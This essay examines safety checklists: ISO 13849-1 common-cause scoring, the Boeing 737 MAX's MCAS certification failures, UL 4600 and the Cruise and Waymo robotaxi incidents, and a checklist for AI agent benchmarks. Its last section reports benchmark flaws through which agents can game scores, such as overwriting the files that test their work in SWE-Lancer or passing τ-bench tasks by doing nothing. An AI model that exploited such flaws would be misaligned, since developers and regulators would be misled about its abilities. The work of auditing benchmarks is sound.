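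Designers get either all the points for a measure or none. A design needs at least 65 points out of 100 to pass, and one that passes is treated as having a β of no more than 2%. The requirement applies only to designs with a second channel or a separate channel that tests the first.

Two designs could protect the tank. In the mixed design, a programmable controller reads an ultrasonic sensor, and a float switch operates a simple relay. To save money, the builders run both sensor cables through one conduit. The matched design uses two identical ultrasonic sensors with separate cables, and two identical controllers running the same program. Its designers are trained in common-cause failure and have done a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The scores below cover sensors and logic together.

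| Measure | Points available | Mixed design | Matched design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of the signal paths | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Different technology, design or physical principle | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overheating and other overloads | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| FMEA to look for common causes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Training of designers in common causes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
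| Protection against electromagnetic interference or contamination | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Protection against heat, vibration, humidity and similar conditions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **75** |

Neither design gets the points for well-tried components. DGUV's guide excludes complex electronics, such as programmable controllers, from that category because they can fail unpredictably.

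Both designs pass, and the matched one scores higher. Suppose the owner fits the lining from the earlier example, which absorbs ultrasonic pulses. Both sensors in the matched design stop giving readings, both controllers keep using their last reading, and the tank overflows. In the mixed design, the float switch would stop the pump. But the mixed design could fail if something crushes the conduit, because the damaged wires may short-circuit so that both channels register a low water level. The owner cannot tell from the totals of 70 and 75 which of these accidents to worry about.

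ISO 13849-1 controls software errors separately from this list, through requirements for developing safety software, which become stricter as the risk rises.

### Points that offset one another

A designer can miss 35 points and still pass, and no measure is worth more than 25, so no single measure is required. A design that lacks both separation and diversity, which are worth 35 points together, can still pass with exactly 65. Of the 256 possible combinations of the eight measures, 72 reach the pass mark, and the standard's simplified method assumes the same 2% ceiling on β for all of them.

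Some offsetting is sensible. A voltage surge that would destroy two electronic controllers may spare a relay, so a design with one controller and one relay depends less on surge protection than a design with two controllers. But if the designers have taken a course on common-cause failure and still put both cables in one conduit, their five points for training do not reduce the risk of losing both cables at once.

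The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has a second scored list that partly solves this problem. DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary of the changes, describes a new annex on electromagnetic interference with 23 measures worth 10 to 30 points each. A two-channel system needs 280 points, and a single-channel one needs 230. The annex marks eight measures as strongly recommended. A designer who omits one of these when it applies must explain in detail how the system achieves equivalent protection, so extra points elsewhere are not enough. The common-cause list has no such rule. If it had one for separation and diversity, the builders of the mixed design would have to justify the shared conduit, and the builders of the matched design would have to justify their identical sensors.

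### Room for disagreement

All-or-nothing scoring makes each judgment matter a great deal. Suppose a second assessor thinks the surge protection does not cover the sensor cables fully enough to earn its 15 points. The mixed design falls to 55 and the matched one to 60, so both fail.

The diversity item leaves even more room for interpretation. Hauke and colleagues list parts from different manufacturers among the examples of diversity. An assessor could therefore cite the guide to give the matched design 20 more points if its second ultrasonic sensor came from another company, raising the total to 95. Another assessor could make the stronger argument that both sensors work on the same principle and would both fail with the new lining.

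The largest item, worth a quarter of all the points, is too easy to award. Product standards already require electronic parts to withstand a certain amount of interference, so a designer might claim the 25 points just for buying compliant parts. Hauke and colleagues warn against this and want a further check that the design has effectively reduced interference as a cause of shared failure.

It is unclear how often assessors disagree. The hospital teams whose FMEA scores differed markedly were also rating a system they knew well, which is a reason to expect some disagreement among checklist assessors. The 2023 edition asks designers to document their engineering judgment, which lets a reviewer see which item assessors disagree about, though it may not make them agree. Designers usually score each subsystem separately, since a precaution that protects the sensors may not protect the switches.

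### Whether the score predicts β

The obvious way to test the checklist would be to score many machines, record their failures for years and compare the observed β with the 2% that a pass implies. Hauke and colleagues report no such comparison. They call the simplified list a compromise that experts can justify "empirically, but not scientifically", yet they cite no measurements to support it.

Such data would be hard to collect because shared failures are rare. Suppose a manufacturer follows 1,000 identical two-channel machines for ten years, with λ = 10⁻⁶ as before. If β is 2%, it should expect fewer than two shared failures and has about one chance in six of seeing none. If β is 10%, it should expect about nine. The manufacturer could probably tell 2% from 10%, but not 2% from 1% or 4%. It would also need complete failure records. DGUV's guide notes that machine builders already struggle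 to document past use well enough to show that a component is proven in service.

Aircraft experience gives further reason for caution. The software behind the Taipei incident had supported more than 8.7 million flights without a similar report. In another of Ashmore and colleagues' cases, all the computers on a military aircraft failed and restarted when the aircraft passed the speed of sound. The pilot did not notice. Engineers found out only because a weapons test required extra telemetry, and the failure would otherwise have gone uncounted.

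Researchers have tested one item on the list, diversity, more directly, though only in software. Ashmore and colleagues summarise an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements. After every program had passed an acceptance test, the experimenters ran a much larger set of tests. The programs shared more faults than they would have if their faults were independent. Van der Meulen and Revilla later studied more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. They found that writing versions in different languages made the faults more diverse, but that the benefit of having several versions shrank as each version became more reliable.

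Students and hobbyists wrote these programs, so the size of the effect may differ for professional safety software. Even so, a designer cannot multiply two programs' failure rates as if they were independent. Diversity also does little about an omission in the shared requirements, because even entirely different programs can both lack a response to the dead sensor.

IEC 61508 treats software more cautiously than hardware. Part 6 converts precautions into a value of β, but Part 3, as Ashmore and colleagues quote it, warns that no algorithm for combining software techniques would be correct for every application.

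### Why standards writers accept the method

The case for the scored list is mainly practical. Machine builders have to make decisions about cables and components before they have failure data, and leaving β out of the calculation is the same as setting it to zero. For the tank, a guess of 2% would be closer to the truth than zero even if the real figure were 10%.

ISO 13849-1 also had to be usable by ordinary machine builders. It keeps the technical measures that experts considered most useful and replaces the range of β values with a single target of 2%. Because the target is fixed, it could be built into a chart from which a designer reads the safety level of the whole design. DGUV's guide says that a β of 2% or less keeps shared failures to an acceptable level, while 10% or more almost cancels the benefit of a second channel. The second claim is too strong for the tank, where two channels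 would still be nine times as good as one at a β of 10%, though this is far below the 114 times that the designer expected.

The standard also guards against optimistic calculations by capping the average time to a dangerous failure that a builder may claim for a channel. In most designs the cap is 100 years, however good the parts are. The tank's channels, at 114 years, would exceed it. DGUV explains that the cap exists partly because these averages leave out systematic failures, such as design mistakes.

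Designers who want to see the effect of a β other than 2% can use a more detailed method. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* describes a companion document to the standard, with a method for calculating failure rates that takes the common-cause factor as an input. This makes the assumption about β visible, but designers still need a source for its value.

NASA's guide for crewed spacecraft does not use a score. Hodson and colleagues ask designers to divide the avionics into regions whose parts share hardware and could therefore fail from a single fault. The designers must also state the number and kinds of failures the system can tolerate, and provide an analysis of common causes. NASA reviews this evidence before approving the design for manufacture. Reviewers see any shared power supply directly, so good training cannot make up for it. This approach takes far more work and expertise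 than adding up eight scores, and that effort is easier to justify for a crewed spacecraft than for a packaging machine.

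## The Boeing 737 MAX

Every Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors to measure the angle at which air met the wings, so its designers did not need to add a second sensor for redundancy. But a flight-control function called MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and false readings from that sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Engineers knew that such sensors fail, and Boeing carried out several formal safety analyses before the aircraft entered service, any of which might have exposed the problem.

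### What MCAS did

Boeing designed the MAX as a more fuel-efficient version of its 737. The new engines were too large for the old position under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a steep turn that pilots must fly for certification, the control column's resistance decreased as they pulled back, but the FAA requires a smooth transition.

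Much of this history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the report relies heavily on Boeing's emails and records.

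Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface of the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

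MCAS used one sensor per flight, alternating between the left and the right, and did not compare their readings. One reason was that Boeing did not rate an MCAS failure as serious enough to require a second sensor. Another was that Boeing had added MCAS to an older single-channel system, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes. (The FAA commissioned this review from its own experts and those of NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.) Boeing had already built a more cautious version for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column.

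The first version of MCAS had some protection against a false sensor reading. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and to flight without a high G-force, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false angle-of-attack reading alone could now activate MCAS in an ordinary climb, which made the sensor a single point of failure.

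### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found that a repair company had miscalibrated the left sensor and that the airline's mechanic had missed the error after installation.

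The false reading set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and MCAS started again. MCAS later activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully reverse the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.

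Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, disconnected its electric motor with two cut-out switches, and landed safely using the manual trim wheel.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, about 59 degrees above the right one. The captain reversed only part of the first nose-down movement. The crew then used the cut-out switches, as an FAA directive issued after the first crash had instructed, but the stabiliser was still out of position. The manual wheel takes more force to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabiliser is out of position. The flight data suggest that the crew reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

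### The functional hazard assessment

To certify an airliner, a manufacturer must answer a series of questions about possible failures, and each answer affects how much more analysis is needed. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers identify how each function could fail and classify the effects. Boeing's assessment correctly included the possibility that MCAS would move the stabiliser as far as it could when it should not move it at all.

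Boeing had pilots try this failure in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser directly without simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but the stick shaker did not activate and their instruments did not disagree. Boeing told the NTSB that it was evaluating the pilots' response to the movement, whatever its cause.

Boeing had asked the right question, but its answer wrongly assumed that the cause would make no difference to the pilots. In the crashes it made a large difference, because the crews had to work out which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first.

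The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs that engineers had used the hazard assessment to document a design they had already chosen. An assessment used this way is unlikely to prompt engineers to add a second sensor.

### The severity rating

The possible ratings were minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing rated the failure "major" in normal flight, meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. A catastrophic failure is one that engineers expect to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

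The rating determined how closely Boeing had to look at the sensor. Indonesia's official accident report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), concluded that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously, as AirInsight quotes it. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, dependence on one sensor would have been very hard to defend. FAA guidance that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes says that no single component's failure should have catastrophic results. (The quotation comes from a circular on smaller aircraft, but FAA guidance for airliners also calls for fail-safe design.)

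Boeing again relied on an assumption about pilots, expecting them to recognise the unwanted movement, trim the aircraft back and, if the movement continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. This was consistent with FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately.

For steeper manoeuvres outside normal flight, Boeing used the more serious rating of "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. It assumed a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range, so MCAS itself had to meet only 10⁻⁴:

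10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The reviewers objected that the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating the risk of a failure. The multiplication also does not show that an ordinary climb is safe, since a false reading could activate MCAS just as easily then. In that case, Boeing relied on the milder rating being correct.

One Boeing engineer had doubted the rating as early as November 2012. In an email about simulator tests, he asked colleagues whether they should classify the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

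### The assumed response time

FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Manufacturers had come to use the four-second total as a design assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and traced the three-second figure to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots found that they took substantially longer, even for events they expected.

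MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the 2016 change made a slow response much more dangerous:

| Time until the pilot stops the movement | Movement with the 0.6-degree limit | Movement with the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54 degrees | 0.54 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

MCAS would have stopped by itself after just over two seconds under the first limit. Under the second, a pilot who took ten seconds to respond had to correct more than twice as much stabilizer movement as one who took four.

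In the crashes, the pilots took longer. The Ethiopian captain first used his trim switches about three seconds after a nine-second movement ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. The Lion Air crew first corrected the trim after a ten-second movement. Both crews had probably been pulling on the column before then, so these figures measure the time to use the trim switches, not the time to notice that something was wrong.

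Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption. In the 2012 simulator tests, one pilot dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds with a colleague's help. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing recorded this result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and no specific rule required Boeing to do so. The MAX's chief project engineer and its general manager said they had not known about the result.

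The test result was a good reason to test more, although two pilots in a simulator could not show how common slow responses were. Boeing could read the test as support for its rating, since according to the same documents about four seconds was typical, and training and teamwork would make the failure less severe. But a typical time is the wrong basis for a safety assessment, because if one pilot in ten takes more than ten seconds, that pilot's passengers are at risk however quickly the average crew responds.

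### The single-failure analysis

Boeing had an analysis meant to trace how single and multiple failures affect the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, engineers considered only the case they thought worst, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. They had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so they did not analyse a single false reading separately, and they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS.

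Analyzing the worst case does not cover the others, because a likelier failure with the same result is a greater risk. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on the same flight once in ten billion flights. A catastrophe that needs both failures may be rare enough to accept, but one that needs a single failure is 100,000 times as likely. This analysis omitted the question about a single sensor.

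Individual engineers did raise the risk of sensor failure. In December 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA wrote: "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation[?]" (AOA is the angle of attack). In June 2016 another email raised the possibility of faulty data, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

That reply may explain how a competent engineer could miss the danger. Software can stop using a sensor that reports its own failure, but a sensor that sends a wrong number appears to be working unless the software checks that number against something else. The last question on Lutz's spacecraft list, about inputs whose absence is dangerous, might have drawn the same mistaken answer. Her question about out-of-range values could have helped with the 74.5-degree reading on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The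 error on the Lion Air flight was smaller, and MCAS would probably have needed the other sensor to detect it.

Engineers and pilots discussed the issue at a meeting on 22 June 2016. According to the minutes, they concluded that other systems would also react to a false reading, that MCAS's effect was small in comparison, and that they did not need to redesign MCAS. Boeing later told the committee that the group had relied on its collective expertise to judge that crews could manage the failure with well-understood techniques. The group therefore considered the question and made the same assumption about pilots as the hazard assessment.

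These emails show that the omission was predictable, because people saw it from the design alone. But hindsight makes the emails look more damning, as it does with the spacecraft losses. Investigators found the emails in about 600,000 pages of records after they knew why the aircraft had crashed.

### The review of changes

The obvious time to repeat the safety questions was March 2016, when Boeing gave MCAS more authority and extended it to ordinary flight. Boeing had based its safety analysis on revision C of the software requirements. Revision D added the low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after revision C.

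Boeing reasoned that MCAS was most critical at high speed, and it had already analysed that case. This reasoning has some basis in physics. The effect of a given movement grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, as with the Model 299's elevator, so a 2.5-degree movement at half the speed has about the same effect as a 0.6-degree movement at full speed (2.5 × ¼ ≈ 0.6). Raising the limit fourfold was therefore less drastic than it sounds.

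But the comparison applies to one movement at a fixed speed. In a dive the aircraft speeds up while the stabiliser is still displaced, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing had concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would fully reverse each movement. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight it and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety issue. After the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the column too heavy to move.

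The sources disagree about whether Boeing repeated the hazard assessment. The NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the change, and that the rating stayed the same. AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed nor repeated false activations. Either way, the tests left out the warnings that a faulty sensor would cause. Boeing may have repeated the hazard assessment, but with the same assumption that had made the original one wrong, and it did not repeat the failure analysis.

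Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. Crews therefore had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser but did not know about MCAS, the function most likely to make them need it.

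### Boeing's and the FAA's accounts

Boeing has maintained that it did not hide MCAS. It says it repeatedly told the FAA and other regulators about the function, described it as new, and reported its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the extended version in test flights. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that some communications included this information, but gives more weight to notes from a 2013 meeting. In that meeting, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS new might bring "greater certification and training impact" and planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system.

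That description was technically correct, but it affected which questions were asked next. The FAA and the manufacturer use an "issue paper" to work out how to show that an unusual feature meets the rules. The MAX had 88 issue papers, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that the FAA would probably have required one if its specialists had understood MCAS, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

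The FAA had few people to notice what was missing. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's own certification organisation had about 1,500 people. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the authority to approve the two safety assessments most relevant to MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing too in the last few months before certification.

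After the Lion Air crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no violation of the rules. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. They may be right, but the international reviewers warn more broadly that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

The pilots' role is also disputed. Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing said the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The safe landing the day before the Lion Air crash shows that a crew could do it. Indonesian investigators also named deficiencies in the Lion Air crew's communication and flying among nine contributing factors, according to Malaysiakini. But the design needed pilots to succeed nearly every time, and they succeeded on only one of three flights.

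### Which changes would have caught the omission

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. In its return-to-service review, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues and MCAS's repeated commands second. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which is wrong, but a disagreement is reason enough to switch MCAS off. Boeing had already rated the loss of MCAS as only a minor failure.

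The wider recommendations date from 2019, before Congress passed a certification law in 2020 and the FAA issued a new rule and guidance on system safety assessments in 2024. When the FAA certified the MAX, manufacturers could still follow guidance from 1988, although an advisory group had recommended an update.

The most useful recommendation for this case came from the international reviewers, who proposed that manufacturers analyse each possible failure of every input, in each phase of flight, instead of one worst case. An engineer doing this for MCAS would have had to write down what happens when one sensor reads too high just after take-off. With the final software, MCAS repeatedly pushes the aircraft's nose down.

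Even then, Boeing could have written that pilots would correct the movement, as it did at the June 2016 meeting. The NTSB's main recommendation addresses this by requiring manufacturers to consider all the warnings that accompany a failure. Pilots would have been much more likely to respond slowly or mistakenly in a simulator test that included the stick shaker and conflicting instrument readings. The NTSB also wants validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. These would have helped with the severity rating, but only if someone had included the sensor failure in the test.

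A rule to repeat the analysis after every change would have worked if it had covered the single-failure analysis and made engineers check whether each earlier assumption still held. One assumption no longer did, because MCAS had stopped requiring the high G-force that once protected the aircraft from a false reading. Repeating the analysis alone would not have been enough, since Boeing's pilots apparently reassessed the hazard in 2016 and reached the same answer.

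The simplest safeguard would have been a design rule against giving one unchecked sensor control over the stabiliser. It would not have depended on estimates of how pilots behave, and the MAX already had a second sensor. Such a rule can be too strict for functions whose failure is minor, which is why certification relies on severity ratings. As a compromise, the international reviewers suggest that the FAA recheck whether a "major" hazard could be catastrophic whenever the main protection is a pilot's action, a check that would have covered MCAS.

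## Prompt lists for self-driving cars and tests of AI agents

Developers of self-driving cars and AI agents have had far fewer accidents to learn from than Boeing's engineers, who could draw on decades of records about failed sensors. People who write checklists for these newer systems therefore have to rely more on experience with similar systems and on foresight.

### What UL 4600 asks

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A month later Mike Wagner, head of the safety firm Edge Case Research, spoke at an event held by the standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and he and UL began discussing a standard for autonomous vehicles. UL published it as UL 4600 in April 2020. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the standard's lead technical contributor, Philip Koopman of Carnegie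 Mellon University, calls it a list of all the "Did you think of that?" things to consider.

The first edition of UL 4600 ran to 281 pages. Its prompts include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. The third and current edition, from March 2023, extends the standard to self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

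UL 4600 covers the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, without prescribing which sensors to fit or which tests to run. Each clause states a requirement, followed by prompts graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The grade indicates how much freedom a developer has to skip the prompt.

A developer can also leave out topics that do not apply to its vehicle, as *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains. A delivery van without seats, for example, needs no argument about passengers opening a door in traffic. The reason for leaving a topic out belongs in the safety case, because it may stop being true. If the developer later adds seats, someone has to notice that the door prompt now applies. Ariane 5's engineers lost track of a reason like this that had been valid for Ariane 4.

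Koopman reassures developers who find the list too long that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". That is fair, but a team has to judge what matters, and the designers and analysts described earlier overlooked a lot when they relied on their own judgment.

When a prompt does apply, the developer answers it with a claim and evidence. For the tyre tread, an invented claim might be that the car always stops in time at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the distance it needs is:

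11.2 × 0.5 + 11.2² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 metres

The evidence then has to show that the sensors detect a black tread on black asphalt from at least 16 metres away, including at night if the car drives at night. A reviewer can challenge the reaction time, the braking figure or the tests.

Developers audit themselves, and an independent assessor, who may work for the same company, then checks mainly that the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case, and a company doesn't have to announce that it complies. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many prompts a developer answered well or how many omissions the prompts revealed.

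It is also hard to establish who uses the standard. UL Standards & Engagement says, without naming any, that vehicle makers and taxi companies have built safety cases with it. It also says that the United States has no mandatory federal rules specifically for autonomous vehicles. Uber, Aurora, Nissan and Intel had people on the panel that approved the first edition, but that does not show that these companies follow the standard.

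### A pedestrian beneath a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the event from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned. The woman had been crossing against the signal and was standing in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic, when a human-driven Nissan hit her and she ended up in the Cruise car's path.

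| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the Cruise car's lane; immediate braking would avoid her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 seconds after | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds after | It stops |
| 1.83 seconds after | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
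| 8.8 seconds after | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries. The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The designers had programmed the car to pull over after a collision and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop. The software had wrongly classed the crash as a side impact, and a mapping error also contributed to the car's moving.

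The design lacked an effective rule to stay still when somebody might be under the car. The software had just braked for an object that it treated as a possible person, and the trapped woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. A table like the one for the tank controller would have needed a separate entry for "stopped after a collision, person's position unknown". The car stopped only because the woman caused a wheel to slip and the software detected the abnormal motion. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

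Koopman's analysis does not link the crash to any particular prompt in UL 4600, whose third edition had come out seven months earlier. The danger was still a known one if cars with human drivers count as similar systems. The investigators wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise staff considered it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and described this as an "insane hypothetical". The sequence of events was unusual, so even if a prompt had described a pedestrian thrown into the car's lane by another vehicle, a developer might have dismissed it as too rare to matter.

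But a person can end up under a car in many ways, and moving off is dangerous in all of them. A better prompt would be "After a collision, how does the car confirm that nobody is underneath before it moves?" This specifies the car's action but leaves open how the person got there.

Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for the remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact but found it already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also suggests keeping a safety driver in the vehicle while the technology is developing. But a waiting car blocks the lane, and San Francisco had repeatedly criticised Cruise for cars that blocked streets and emergency crews. Koopman can imagine how that pressure led to a design that cleared the lane quickly. A reviewer with a prompt about blocked traffic but none about trapped people would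 have approved that design.

Cruise also had a playbook for responding to crashes, a kind of operating checklist, but staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". They first classified the crash as minor. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors alerted the emergency services, and a bystander called them.

The next day, Cruise left the dragging out of its required report to the federal safety regulator. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and on 2 November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company later cut 24% of its workforce.

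### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, with some exceptions for divided roads. The traffic code and the driver's handbook therefore already covered this situation, whether or not a standard also included a prompt for it.

In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could pass stopped school buses. Federal regulators had opened an investigation two months earlier, after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. Waymo had already updated the software before the recall, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update. In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

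Adding "Does the car stop for school buses?" to a checklist would probably have achieved little, since a developer could have honestly answered "yes". Like the Cruise car, the Atlanta car stopped and then set off while the reason for stopping was still there. Designers of both cars needed to state what must be true before the car moves again. For a school bus, the lights must be off and the stop arm folded, and the car must be able to confirm this from wherever it has stopped. The violations after the update are also a reason to collect new evidence for the safety case whenever the software changes.

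### A checklist for tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks, to compare agents. An omission in a benchmark may not injure anyone, but it can produce a misleading score for an ability that developers and regulators want to measure.

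*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which was written to find such omissions. The checklist relies on two conditions, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the benchmark records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. A school exam would fail the first condition if the answers were pinned to the wall, and the second if the examiner marked wrong answers as right.

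To build the list, Zhu and colleagues collected 78 benchmarks that major AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards. They classed 25 as tests of agents and chose 17 of the most widely used for study. They combined good practice from these benchmarks with reports of known flaws, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience. The list has 43 items, with ten on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on how designers report the results. The paper gives sources for 41 of them, and although the field is young, 18 of those go back at least partly to a flaw in an existing benchmark.

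They then applied the list to ten benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. These five had some of the clearest errors:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serve customers | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
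| SWE-Lancer | Write software | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Program graphics chips | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | Correctness is about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Marking accepts some empty or padded answers | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operate a computer | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

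Some tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should look up the rules and refuse. The benchmark checks only that the database has not changed, so an agent that never reads the request also passes. Such an agent did better than one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

This would have been easy to expose by following one item on the list, which is to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. GAIA was the only one of the ten benchmarks whose designers had reported anything of the kind.

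Finding flaws in seven of ten benchmarks is little evidence of how well the checklist works on new material. The items that τ-bench, SWE-Lancer and KernelBench failed in the table all came from problems in those benchmarks, so the list was bound to fit them. OSWorld is a better test, because the item it failed about depending on resources that change came from a different benchmark.

The scoring was also inconsistent in places. KernelBench earned a point because it runs programs in separate processes, but lost one because the reference program runs in the same process as the agent's. In the detailed assessment, WebArena passed the item on checking the accuracy of its AI judge, but it failed the same item in the main text.

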